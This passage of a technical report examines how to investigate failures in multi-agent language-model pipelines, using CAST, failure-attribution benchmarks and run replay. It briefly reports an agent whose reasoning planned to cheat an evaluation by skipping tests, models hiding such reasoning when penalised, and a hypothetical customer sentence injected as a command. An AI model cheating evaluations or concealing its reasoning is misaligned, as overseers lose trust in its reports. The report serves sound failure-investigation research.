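| Checker | Confirm the refund | Reported success | Its instructions mentioned only stuck payments | A completed refund was a correct one |
| Developers | Build a pipeline that follows the rules | Put no check before the payment | They had tested with a store that held one rule | The store would always hold one rule |
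| Policy owner | Keep the rules up to date | Left the old rule in the store | Staff still needed it for orders placed last year | Only people read the store, and they look at dates |
| Managers | Decide what the pipeline may do alone | Required approval only above 500 euros | They had copied the limit from the one for human staff | Mistakes below the limit would be rare |

The policy owner's row gives a reason to change the repair. One of the earlier why-chains ended by proposing that someone be given the job of removing old rules, but this would take away a document that employees need to handle last year's orders. The investigator learns this only by asking the policy owner why she kept the old rule, and an investigator following a why-chain that treats the rule as neglect has no reason to ask.

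To fill in the last three rows, the investigator would have to interview the people concerned and read test plans, emails and approval settings.

### Flaws across the structure and recommendations

Step four concerns weaknesses that involve several controllers. At the shop, the only person who knows the current rate never sees payments. The developers relied on the policy owner to keep a single rule, while she relied on readers to check the date. Either assumption would have been harmless if the other side had known about it.

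The shop also introduced the pipeline without anyone reviewing how it would change the use of the document store. The store had worked well while only people used it, but nobody considered what the pipeline's use of it would mean for two documents with the same title. At Moerdijk, too, a safe arrangement became unsafe because the conditions around it had changed.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found related gaps in a generic AI company that uses its own coding agents, which they reconstructed from public documents. The documents described in some detail who or what enforces rules, such as the list of commands an agent may run, but not who writes those rules and keeps them current. Without such an owner, nobody receives feedback when the rules drift. The documents also named someone who could expand the use of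 a model before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that real companies may have such people without disclosing it. The shop has a similar imbalance, since its managers can launch the pipeline but the bookkeeper who finds a wrong payment cannot pause it.

In step five, the investigator turns the flaws into recommendations and gives each one to somebody.

| Recommendation | Who acts | Flaw |
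|---|---|---|
| Store each rule with a start and end date, and search by the date of the order | Policy owner, developers | Old and current rules looked alike |
| Have the payment tool look up the rate itself and refuse any other amount | Developers | Nothing enforced the constraint |
| Send the policy owner a daily list of refunds above the current rate | Developers | She received no feedback |
| Let the bookkeeper pause refunds | Managers | Nobody who saw the payments could stop them |
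| Consult the policy owner before a new program reads the store | Managers | Nobody reviewed the change |

The second recommendation is probably the most valuable. When the percentage is fixed, ordinary software can make the comparison, so the shop gets the protection of a hold without the delay of human approval. The third has to be a list of individual refunds, because an average would hide the problem. If one of a hundred refunds on equal orders is 50% and the rest are 20%, the average is only 20.3%.

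New controls can create new hazards. If someone enters a wrong end date, the payment tool will refuse correct refunds, which is an unsafe control action of the first type. The shop therefore needs to check later whether each change works as intended.

The example shows that CAST requires the investigator to ask extra questions about every controller, including those far from the payment, and about the feedback each one received. Because the answers here are invented, it cannot show that CAST finds more than a careful series of "why" questions would.

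### When the controllers are language models

Leveson describes two kinds of process model, a person's mental model and the variables where ordinary software keeps the relevant facts. A language model's context window serves as much of its process model. If the shop kept the full prompts, the investigator can read the exact text in the refund agent's context window at step 4, which isn't possible with an operator's mental model.

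But the context is only part of the process model. A language model also has tendencies from its training, such as relying on the first search result, and these do not appear in any log. The table's entry "the first result was the rule in force" is therefore a hypothesis. The investigator can test it by repeating the step with the results in a different order.

Each agent also has its own context. The date of the rule was in the orchestrator's context but not in the refund agent's, so two controllers in the same run had different process models. People in an organisation can correct such differences in conversation, but agents in a pipeline may be able to correct them only at the handoff.

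Authority is also less stable in an agent pipeline than in a factory, because the control structure can change during a run and not only when management changes it. If a model chooses which agent acts next, the order of command may differ between runs. Text that an agent reads can also act as a command. If the customer had written "my order falls under the 50% rule", the sentence would have entered the orchestrator's context along with the developers' instructions. Ezell and colleagues describe "instruction hierarchies", under which a model should rank instructions by their source and put those in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) above a user's, but they add that an agent may still resolve a conflict between instructions in an undesirable way. It therefore seems sensible to draw the control structure twice, once as the developers designed it and once as the trace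 shows it at the moment of failure.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI system can be both a controller and the thing under control. For example, the developers direct the orchestrator, which directs the refund agent. The paper provides prompts for finding how control can be lost in a simple loop that contains AI. It does not yet fully address systems with several agents or with no single controller, which are the cases a pipeline investigator most needs it to cover.

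The largest difference is in how far investigators can rely on stated reasons. In CAST, they ask people why they acted as they did. Safety science usually assumes, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC*, that the people who run a system generally act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with the information they have. An agent's stated reasons, however, may not be its actual ones. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. They also cite a finding that penalising models for such reasoning can lead them to hide the behaviour.

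An investigator can still usefully ask "Why did this make sense to the agent?" by treating it as a question about what the model would usually do given the same context and instructions. Running the model repeatedly can provide the answer without a statement from the agent. CAST's refusal to blame also suits agents, since blaming a model achieves nothing. The assumption of good faith is harder to apply, because an investigator should not rule out in advance that an agent was pursuing something other than its task. That possibility matters in real multi-agent cases such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

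### A CAST of a biased medical algorithm

There seems to be no published CAST of an agent pipeline. The closest work is *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Walsh and Schulker first analysed 100 incidents from the public AI Incident Database in which an AI system had caused tangible harm or nearly done so, and they found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards.

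The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These occurred mainly with AI systems that move, often because a machine did not keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mainly where software helped make decisions in courts, workplaces or social services. Walsh and Schulker conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions behind them may be. If so, a shop analysing a refund pipeline can start from the hazards of any payment system. The frequencies are less reliable, because the database draws on news articles, as Ezell and colleagues note, and so misses incidents that journalists did not report.

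Walsh and Schulker then carried out a full five-step CAST of one incident. A health system had a programme of extra care for patients with complex needs, but places were limited. An algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and doctors evaluated those between the 55th and 97th. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggests that other Black patients who needed the programme had not got in.

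The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs from past insurance claims, and the health system used the prediction as a measure of medical need. Kroll and colleagues explain that, in the United States, less money goes toward caring for Black patients than for white patients with equivalent conditions. A Black patient's score could therefore be too low for their medical need even when the cost prediction was accurate.

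| Controller | Role in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved the model | They could not see how it worked and had no feedback on its results |
| Engineers | Chose costs as the measure of need | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure available, and had no feedback either |
| Algorithm | Did not select patients with complex needs | It was predicting claims, not needs |
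| Doctors | Did not select them either | Selection was automatic, they trusted the model, and they showed a similar bias |

Across the control structure, Walsh and Schulker found that the algorithm had a lot of authority, that nobody could see how its decisions turned out, and that doctors and administrators had knowledge the engineers could have used. They recommend involving medical experts in the design, predicting a different measure such as the number of active chronic conditions, publishing anonymised results, and trying other ways to divide the work between the algorithm and the doctors. They caution that giving doctors the final decision helps only if the doctors do not share the bias.

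Kroll and colleagues add that the developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. This strengthens the case for examining process models. An investigator who concluded that the developers ignored bias would have been wrong, and more training on the importance of fairness might have changed nothing.

The system in this case was a single model that produced a score, with no tool calls, handoffs or shifts in authority during a run, so it was not an agent pipeline. The case supports using CAST to analyse the people and organisations around an AI system, who matter just as much around a pipeline, but it is no evidence that the method can analyse interactions between agents. Walsh and Schulker also report no interviews, so the reasons in the table may be partly inference.

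### A lighter alternative with three factors

Interviewing managers may be too much work for a shop that has lost 60 euros. Ezell and colleagues offer a shorter framework, which sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task.

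| Factor | What it includes | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code around the model) | The summary format has no field for a date |
| Contextual | The task definition, the tools, and the information the agent uses | Two rules have the same title |
| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, and carrying out the action | The policy agent took the first result to be current |

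Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four cognitive functions with an assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and write a duplicate (observation), fail to understand that a subscription needs repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form instead of using the payment company's safer one (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). They use "cognitive" only as a label for visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

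Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, but system and contextual factors cause them, so an investigator who records only "the policy agent misunderstood which rule applied" has not finished. A factor can fit more than one group, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting it wherever it best helps someone find a correction. The missing date, for example, is a system factor for the orchestrator's developer and a contextual factor for the refund agent, because the agent received incomplete information.

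One person with good logs could fill in this table in about an hour, without drawing a control structure. Ezell and colleagues also link each group to the records that would confirm it, which neither the five whys nor the fishbone does. The framework is weaker on people. It draws on aviation methods that include supervision and the organisation, but its own three groups begin with design and development choices. The 500-euro limit would appear under "tools" as a missing restriction, but the framework would not lead an investigator to ask why the managers chose that limit. It also has no group for handoffs, so a pipeline investigator has to apply it to each agent separately and treat the previous agent's message as information.

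The framework has had little testing. Ezell and colleagues apply it to one real case, EchoLeak, using public information, and say their list of factors is incomplete. The framework seems a good first pass for ordinary failures, but CAST is worth the extra work when the loss is serious or when the same structure handles thousands of payments.

### Effort, boundaries and missing trials

STAMP's methods can produce a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Considering four types of unsafe action for each control action gives 80 possibilities, and considering four scenarios for each possibility gives 320 scenarios. CAST produces less because the investigator starts from what happened, but every controller still needs its own analysis. Language models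 can help list the possibilities. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they explored possible problems effectively when they followed the checklist, though people still have to decide which problems matter.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried CAST with its own staff. According to *Investigation of the Use of CAST* (2021), the participants learned the concepts and all agreed that the agency could benefit from the method. The report also concludes that adopting it would take investment, and that a small team with varied backgrounds gets the best results. A company with three developers may not have such a team.

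The extra work tends to produce more findings. MIT PSAS, a university group that publishes work on STAMP, lists a 2024 CAST of an incident with laboratory test data in a clinic. The analysis led to dozens of recommendations beyond the changes made after the first investigation. More recommendations are not necessarily better, since somebody has to pay for them and choose among them, and the count doesn't measure how many incidents they prevent.

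The result also depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. If the refund analysis covers only the agents, it leaves out the policy owner and the reason the old rule was still there. If it extends to the company that trained the model, the model's preference for the first search result becomes a flaw to explain. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They argue that these methods make such judgments open to inspection but do not remove them. That is an advantage over a chain of whys, which leaves little record of how the investigator chose each question. But the critics' complaint that investigators choose where to stop also applies to CAST.

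CAST does not assign responsibility either. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a certified record for attributing harm among agents, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free, with investigators asking why and how a loss happened rather than who caused it. Courts, insurers and regulators also need to know who contributed and how much. *AUDITA* is meant to supply the evidence for both kinds of inquiry. An engineer who needs to know which agent went wrong first has a similar problem, because the CAST table gives all seven controllers a role in the loss but does not put any of them first.

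The most serious gap is the lack of comparisons. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist even for STPA. She considers the best one to be a study of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined it using HAZOP, an established method in which analysts look for deviations from normal operation. The team produced 436 actions but missed a flaw in the automatic shutdown that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second expert team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, then applied STPA to the same design without knowing about the fire, and found the flaw.

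The result is impressive, but it concerns one plant and a method for predicting accidents, not investigating them. John Thomas, who co-wrote the comparison, also wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson. The plant entered the study after an incident that HAZOP had missed, so it was a hard case for HAZOP from the start.

No trial appears to have compared methods of investigating failures in agent pipelines. Researchers could run one by giving the same failed runs to several teams, some using CAST and others the five whys or the three factors. They would then carry out each team's recommendations and count how often the failure returned. Ma and colleagues' repair experiment had a similar design, but it compared amounts of information about a fault rather than methods of investigation.

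## Finding the faulty agent and step by reading the trace

An engineer reading a trace usually wants one place to start. Failure attribution, unlike CAST, provides this by naming one agent and one step. Researchers have measured how often it is right, but the scores depend heavily on how the people who labelled the test cases interpreted "the faulty step".

### Two definitions of the decisive step

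Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and others set out the task in 2025 together with Who&When, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers) made of failed runs. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action of agent i at step t, replace it with a correct one, and call the resulting run τ[i, t]. The action is a decisive error if the replacement turns failure into success, so the set of decisive errors is

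C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i, t]) = 0}

A run can contain several. The label then goes to the earliest, the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t.

In the refund run, steps 2 and 4 belong to C(τ), and step 3 may too, depending on whether the refund agent would have acted on the date. Step 5 comes too late to belong. The label therefore goes to step 2, the earliest step in the set.

The definition lets the steps after the replaced one adjust and assumes that they are then correct, which makes the test too easy to pass. For example, the orchestrator might also have mistyped the parcel number at step 1, in a run where no later step used it. If we correct the number and assume that every later step is correct too, the customer receives 40 euros. The typo therefore counts as a decisive error, and it gets the label because it is the earliest one, even though it had no effect on the payment.

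One fix is to change only what correcting the typo would change. The policy agent would then still retrieve last year's rule and the run would still fail, so the typo would not be blamed. This requires knowing how the agents would have reacted to the corrected number, which the trace does not show.

Labellers generally don't test whether a correction would work. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which follows the labelling practice of Who&When, annotators judge from the trace without carrying out any correction. A sensible annotator will ignore a harmless typo, so the flaw in the definition probably matters less than it could. A bigger worry is that these annotators could see answers suggested by three language models. If the suggestions influenced the labels, models that researchers later test on them may appear more accurate than they are.

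Chen and colleagues ask a different question in TraceElephant, their collection of complete traces: from which step on was the run lost? Write τ≤t for the run up to and including step t, and τ′ for a feasible continuation of it. The failure step is

t* = min {t : Z(τ≤t followed by τ′) = 1 for every feasible τ′}

In one example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch the invention misses it. Who&When labels the invention as the faulty step, while TraceElephant labels the verifier's miss, because the run could still have been saved until then.

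For the refund run, this gives step 4. The refund agent could still ask how old the rule is until it sends the money, which can't be recovered afterwards. This assumes "feasible" covers anything the agents could do. If it covers only what these agents would actually do, and the refund agent pays whatever rate it receives, the run is lost at step 3, when the undated summary goes out. The narrower reading is hard to apply consistently. If the summary format never has room for a date, the run was already lost at step 2, and if the agents were perfectly predictable, every failed run would be lost from the start.

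| Definition | What it asks | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run? | Step 2 |
| TraceElephant, counting anything the agents could do | After which step was failure certain? | Step 4 |
| TraceElephant, counting only what these agents would do | After which step was failure certain? | Step 3 |

Both questions are worth asking, because step 2 is where to look for a repair and step 4 is where to add a safeguard. But a model's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on the other, and a model that isn't told which definition applies can lose marks for a reasonable answer.

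### Three ways to use a language model as the reader

The Who&When paper tests three ways of showing a trace to a language model. In the simplest, the model receives the whole trace and names the agent and the step in one answer. In step-by-step reading, the model receives the trace one step at a time from the beginning, checks after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred, and stops when it identifies one. In binary search, the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

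Searching a 145-step trace takes one model call if the model reads it whole, up to 145 if it goes step by step, and about eight if it uses binary search. Binary search finds the right step only if all eight answers are right. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, that happens in only 43% of cases (0.9⁸). The first answer may also be the hardest. In the refund run, the 100 euros appear near the end, so a reader would be tempted to choose the wrong half.

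Step-by-step reading has a different weakness, because the model must recognise a mistake before it has seen its consequences. At step 2, last year's rule looks fine. A model that reads the whole trace sees both the rule and the payment, but in a long run they may be a hundred pages apart.

### The first results, from 2025

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, but the systems are less varied than that number suggests. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that two agent systems produced the two parts of the benchmark. CaptainAgent produced 126 short runs, and Magentic-One produced 58 long ones. The 127 systems are presumably Magentic-One plus each team that CaptainAgent assembled.

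For the Who&When paper, three annotators each spent between 23 and 31 hours labelling traces. They marked a good part of their own labels as uncertain and settled disagreements over some of those by discussion. The best automatic accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent, achieved by reading the whole trace at once, and 14.2% for naming the step, achieved by reading step by step. The best step accuracy was about 25% on the short runs, which average nine steps, and about 9% on the long ones, which average 52.

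When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on TraceElephant with GPT-4o, the methods ranked differently. Given the correct answer to the task, the model found the right step in 28% of failures by reading the whole trace, 17% by reading step by step, and 13% by binary search. They suspect that step-by-step reading did worse because their runs were longer, which made the later prompts too long for the model to use well. Whole-trace reading fell to 23% without the correct answer, a condition closer to that of a bookkeeper who suspects a refund but has not yet looked up the current rule.

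Accuracy also depended on where in the run the fault occurred. In the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. But the faults in that system were concentrated in the early steps, where the orchestrator makes its plan. Chen and colleagues argue that these faults are harder to find because a bad plan does no visible damage until a later step that depends on it fails.

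### Newer models on the same benchmark

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, University of Virginia and Nokia, October 2026) tested five recent commercial models on Who&When.

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
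| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

With no special method, these models found the faulty step in 43–52% of the short runs and 25–39% of the long ones, compared with about 25% and 9% for the best results in the original Who&When paper. Specialised methods described below had already reached similar scores on the short runs. The percentages in the table are consistent with 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark, so small differences mean little. For example, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 5 on the long runs by only one run.

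Zheng and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same table. They also prompted seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones did not reliably beat the smaller ones, so they infer that size alone will not close the gap. That seems right among the small models. But in this comparison those models found the faulty step in only 8–22% of the short runs and at most 11% of the long ones, and even the weakest commercial score in each part of the benchmark was about twice the best small-model score. Capability clearly helps, but not yet enough for an investigator to accept the named step without checking it.

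### A small model may locate more than it reports

The paper's main experiment used small open models, whose internal activations the researchers could read. They trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations at the end of each step, to score how likely that step was to be the faulty one, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer. On the short runs, probes found the right step in 37–48% of cases, depending on the model, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 11–24%. On the long runs, probes found it in 18–29% of cases and the best prompting method in 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

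The researchers then tried to make the models use what the probes had found. Some attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier text to draw on) focus on the faulty step more often than other heads do. The researchers used votes from up to five of these heads to choose a step, then shifted the activations of the heads that most influence the printed answer towards that step. This method, called *grafting*, raised step accuracy above that of the best prompting method for every model, to 22–38% on the short runs and 11–29% on the long ones.

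It may be too strong to say that a model "knows" what a probe recovers. The probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model saw none, so the probe could have learned patterns specific to the benchmark as well as signs of error. Activations can also carry information about a step's position, which alone predicts some of the labels, as described at the end of this section. Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, but it also needs labelled examples to choose the heads. Neither method works on a commercial model whose activations the investigator can't see. For now, a team would do better prompting a strong model than probing a small one.

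### Long runs and the limits of human agreement

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs from tasks including software repair, travel planning and web browsing. The runs average 156 steps, far longer than those in Who&When, and typically continue for 48 steps after the faulty one. In one example, a travel-planning agent records the nightly price of a lodging as the price for two nights. Later checks correct a different arithmetic error in the budget but not this one.

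The label goes to the earliest step that introduces a decisive error, provided the error is relevant to the failure and remains uncorrected at the end of the run. If an instruction already contains the error and the recipient only carries it out, the label goes to the step that gave the instruction. This rule excludes the harmless typo and selects step 2 in the refund run.

Twenty-two computer science students labelled the runs, and some runs received more than one independent label. Two annotators named the same agent in 66% of comparisons but the same step in only 40%. In 38% of comparisons, the steps they named were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs that stayed unclear or had poor support. The final labels are therefore better than a single annotator's, but an automatic reader that misses the labelled step may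 sometimes pick one that a careful person would also pick.

With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods still found the exact faulty step in only 3–13% of runs, compared with 30–36% on Who&When. The tasks differ as well as the lengths, so length may not explain the whole drop.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, RCTA, reached 24% for the step and 51% for the agent. It cuts the trace into segments, summarises each and lists suspicious steps. For each of those steps, it retrieves the original text and adds the most recent instruction its agent had received. The model then classifies the error as already present in the instruction or introduced when the agent carried it out. In the refund run, RCTA would probably flag the payment and attach the orchestrator's summary, which would show that the 50% was already there. It could trace the error from the summary back to the policy agent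 only if it had also listed step 2 as suspicious.

On a smaller sample of 200 runs, the researchers compared five models as readers:

| Model | Whole trace: step | RCTA: step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 3.5% | 13.5% |

On these long traces, organising the evidence mattered more than choosing a stronger model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA beat GPT-5.6 Sol without it. Removing any one of RCTA's four components lowered the score, but never by more than chance could explain in 200 runs, so it is unclear which components contribute to the improvement.

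RCTA came within five steps of the labeled step in 37% of the full set. A near miss helps an engineer, who can read eleven steps much faster than 156.

### Dependency graphs and imagined corrections

Other methods also try to keep the model reading the trace from settling on the most visible mistake. *SAFARI* gives the model tools to search a long trace and a short-term memory for what it finds, so it never has to load the whole trace at once. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model list every minor deviation in the trace and then draw a dependency graph around them. An arrow connects one step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model judges both conditions, which are close to the two tests of Why-Because Analysis.

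The model uses the graph to propose a decisive error, and DCFA then examines the neighbouring steps. The model writes a corrected version of the whole trace, joins the corrected steps up to some point to the original steps after it, and predicts how the combined run would end. If correcting a particular step moves the predicted result much closer to the correct answer, that step becomes the main suspect.

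DCFA improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods, in tests with six language models. But it never reruns the agents. In the refund run, the model would have to construct an inconsistent trace, in which the policy agent finds the 20% rule but the refund agent still pays 100 euros, and then predict the outcome. DCFA also needs the right answer in advance to make its corrections. Replaying the run with the change made would show what actually happens, so the model wouldn't have to guess.

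Extra structure also takes more time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compared running times on Who&When and measured about two seconds per trace for whole-trace reading and about 24 seconds for CHIEF, a method that turns the trace into a layered graph and works backwards through it. Both take far less time than an annotator would, so the difference matters mainly to a company that wants to examine thousands of failures a day.

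### Training a model to attribute failures

A company could instead train a model on failures whose faulty step it already knows. Since labelling by hand is slow, researchers generate the examples. *AgenTracer* builds its training data partly by replaying failed runs with corrections and partly by using a program to insert faults into runs. The resulting model has 8 billion parameters and beat much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. It found the faulty step in 43% of the short runs when it had the correct answer to the task and in 37% when it did not. In the long runs, it found the step 21% of the time.

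*StepFinder* (2026) has a language model rewrite failed runs with a different error each time and record where it put the error. This yielded 4,168 training examples from 278 tasks. The procedure takes little effort, but it includes no check that the recorded error causes the rewritten run to fail.

In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replay a successful run exactly up to some step, insert an error there and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only the runs whose result changes from success to failure. Their 12,326 failed runs cover text, images and video, 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error. Each run is labelled with the faulty agent, the step and the kind of error.

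These labels have a firmer basis than an annotator's judgement, since the researchers inserted the errors themselves and saw the runs fail. Some doubt remains because agents do not behave identically twice, so a run might have failed from that point even without the inserted error. The runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps by Zhang and colleagues' count, and inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make unprompted. Who&When Pro is therefore a good source of training data and a clean test of whether a reader can find a known fault. LongRCA Bench is probably the better guide to how well a reader will find the fault in an ordinary failure in a long run.

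### A rule that never reads the trace

These scores need a baseline for comparison. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step. It was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of failed runs. GPT-4o reading the trace did worse on all three sets. So did a method that picks the step with the most unusual internal activations, which scored 31%, 53% and 12%.

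The runs come from τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent with access to a database serves airline or shop customers. Most of the failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up and hands the customer to a human without making any wrong changes. In one four-step run, the agent looks up the customer's details, reasons about them and transfers the conversation, although it could have changed the booking itself.

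Such a run has no step that made success impossible, so Naagarajan and Streif by convention labeled the step where the agent gave up. That step is nearly always at or near the end. Some runs have only one step, so any rule would pick the correct one. The high scores therefore reflect how the researchers wrote the labels, as they acknowledge. In two further sets of their own runs, which used other models as the agent, the agents failed in different ways, and the last-step rule scored 15% and 41%.

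The readers were also applying a different definition of the faulty step from the one used to score them. Another model, Mistral-Small-24B, had been picking an early cause, which is the correct answer under Who&When's definition. When the researchers told it that the answer for an omission was the step where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

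Naagarajan and Streif replayed the recorded database changes to get a label that does not depend on convention. After each step, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the correct final database. A step is verifiably decisive if this was possible before it but not after. In a second, larger collection of runs, only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for shop tasks. On 38 failures with a verified step, the best fixed-position rule scored 44%, hardly more than the 42.5% expected from random guessing on runs this short.

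The 530 runs outside the 11% may still contain identifiable mistakes. The replay test, like TraceElephant's definition, looks for the step at which failure became certain. An agent that misreads a booking and then gives up has made a mistake, but has not made success impossible. The refund run would pass the test at step 4 if the payment cannot be reversed. If the refund agent had sent the customer to a human instead, no step would pass, even though the policy agent would still have retrieved the wrong rule.

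The share also varies a lot with the task and the criterion. In a newer version of τ-bench, it was 63% for shop tasks and 87% for telephone support. For a coding agent, it was 8% when the researchers counted a run as recoverable only if the repaired program passed all its tests after the correct patch was applied, and 52% when they required only that the patch could still be applied.

### Which methods beat a fixed position

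Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers report the gain over the best rule that ignores the content:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed-position rule

The fixed-position rules always name the first, the middle or the last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, to avoid favouring a rule that happened to suit the test cases. A statistical test then checks whether the method's gain could be due to chance, with a stricter threshold when many methods are compared at once. In the five-step refund run, the three rules name steps 1, 3 and 5. The middle rule would be right under the narrower reading of TraceElephant's definition, even though it ignores the contents of the trace.

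They had only total scores for published results on Who&When, so they used a simpler test that allows for uncertainty in both the method and the rule. Besides AgenTracer and CHIEF, the table includes RAFFLES, which searches for the fault by explicit reasoning, and CORRECT, which applies condensed knowledge of earlier errors to new traces.

| Method | Runs | Step accuracy | Gain in points | Clear advantage? |
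|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, with the correct answer | Short | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Short | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without it | Short | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best result in the Who&When paper | Short | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Long | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
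| CORRECT | Long | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best result in the Who&When paper | Long | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

After the correction, the original Who&When results no longer show attribution skill, but the specialised methods in the table still do on the short runs. On the long runs, only RAFFLES and CHIEF do, and with 58 runs their true gain could be as low as two points.

A slightly stronger baseline is to always name the second step, which is right in 26% of the short runs, just above the best result in the original paper. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still beat it comfortably. The commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested also beat it, scoring 43–52%, though on about half the runs. Their probes of small models do too, so position cannot explain all of what the probes found. On the long runs, always naming the ninth step scores 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 25%, but that is seven runs out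 of 28 and could still be luck.

The same precaution applies to naming the agent. In LongRCA Bench, always blaming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks is right 40% of the time. RCTA beats this rule at 51%, but the five earlier methods score only 19–28%. The rule has an unfair advantage because its frequencies come from the same runs it is scored on. Before paying for an automatic trace reader, a team could still label a few dozen of its own failures by hand and check how often blaming a single agent, such as the policy agent, would have been right.

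## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

An investigator who reads a trace and blames the policy agent at step 2 is guessing what would have happened if step 2 had gone differently. The investigator can test the guess by replaying the run, which means restoring it to the suspected step, changing something there and letting the agents continue.

### Why a successful rerun proves little

A rerun can succeed by chance, without any repair. If the shop's developers add "use the current rule" to the policy agent's instructions and a test run then pays 40 euros, they still need to know how often the pipeline pays 40 euros without the new sentence.

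To measure how much reruns achieve on their own, Luan and colleagues fully reran each of their 536 failed runs up to three times, which repaired 6.90% of the failures. Showing the agents their failed answer and asking them to reflect on it repaired 4.29%, and adding a critic's standard advice to check assumptions and evidence repaired 3.73%. The differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the feedback helped.

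A run that succeeded can also fail when repeated. The researchers repeated each of 54 successful runs three times, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A different outcome after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change caused it.

A rerun can pass even when the fault remains. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the extracted web pages did not contain the observations. In a rerun, the system still lacked them, but it answered 30% and stated that it was relying on general historical patterns. The answer happened to be correct, so it passed the automatic check.

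### How SymTrace restores a run

SymTrace, the system that Luan and colleagues built, avoids repeating the early steps by chance. It works from the recorded bundle described earlier, and proceeds as follows:

1. It restarts the original pipeline with the same task, initial state and configuration.
2. Whenever an agent is about to call a model or a tool, SymTrace intercepts the request and compares its position and content with the next entry in the record.
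3. If they match, it returns the recorded result without making the call. If they don't, it stops and reports where the two runs diverged.
4. At the chosen step, it adds any repair instruction to the request and makes the call for real. Everything after that step also runs live.

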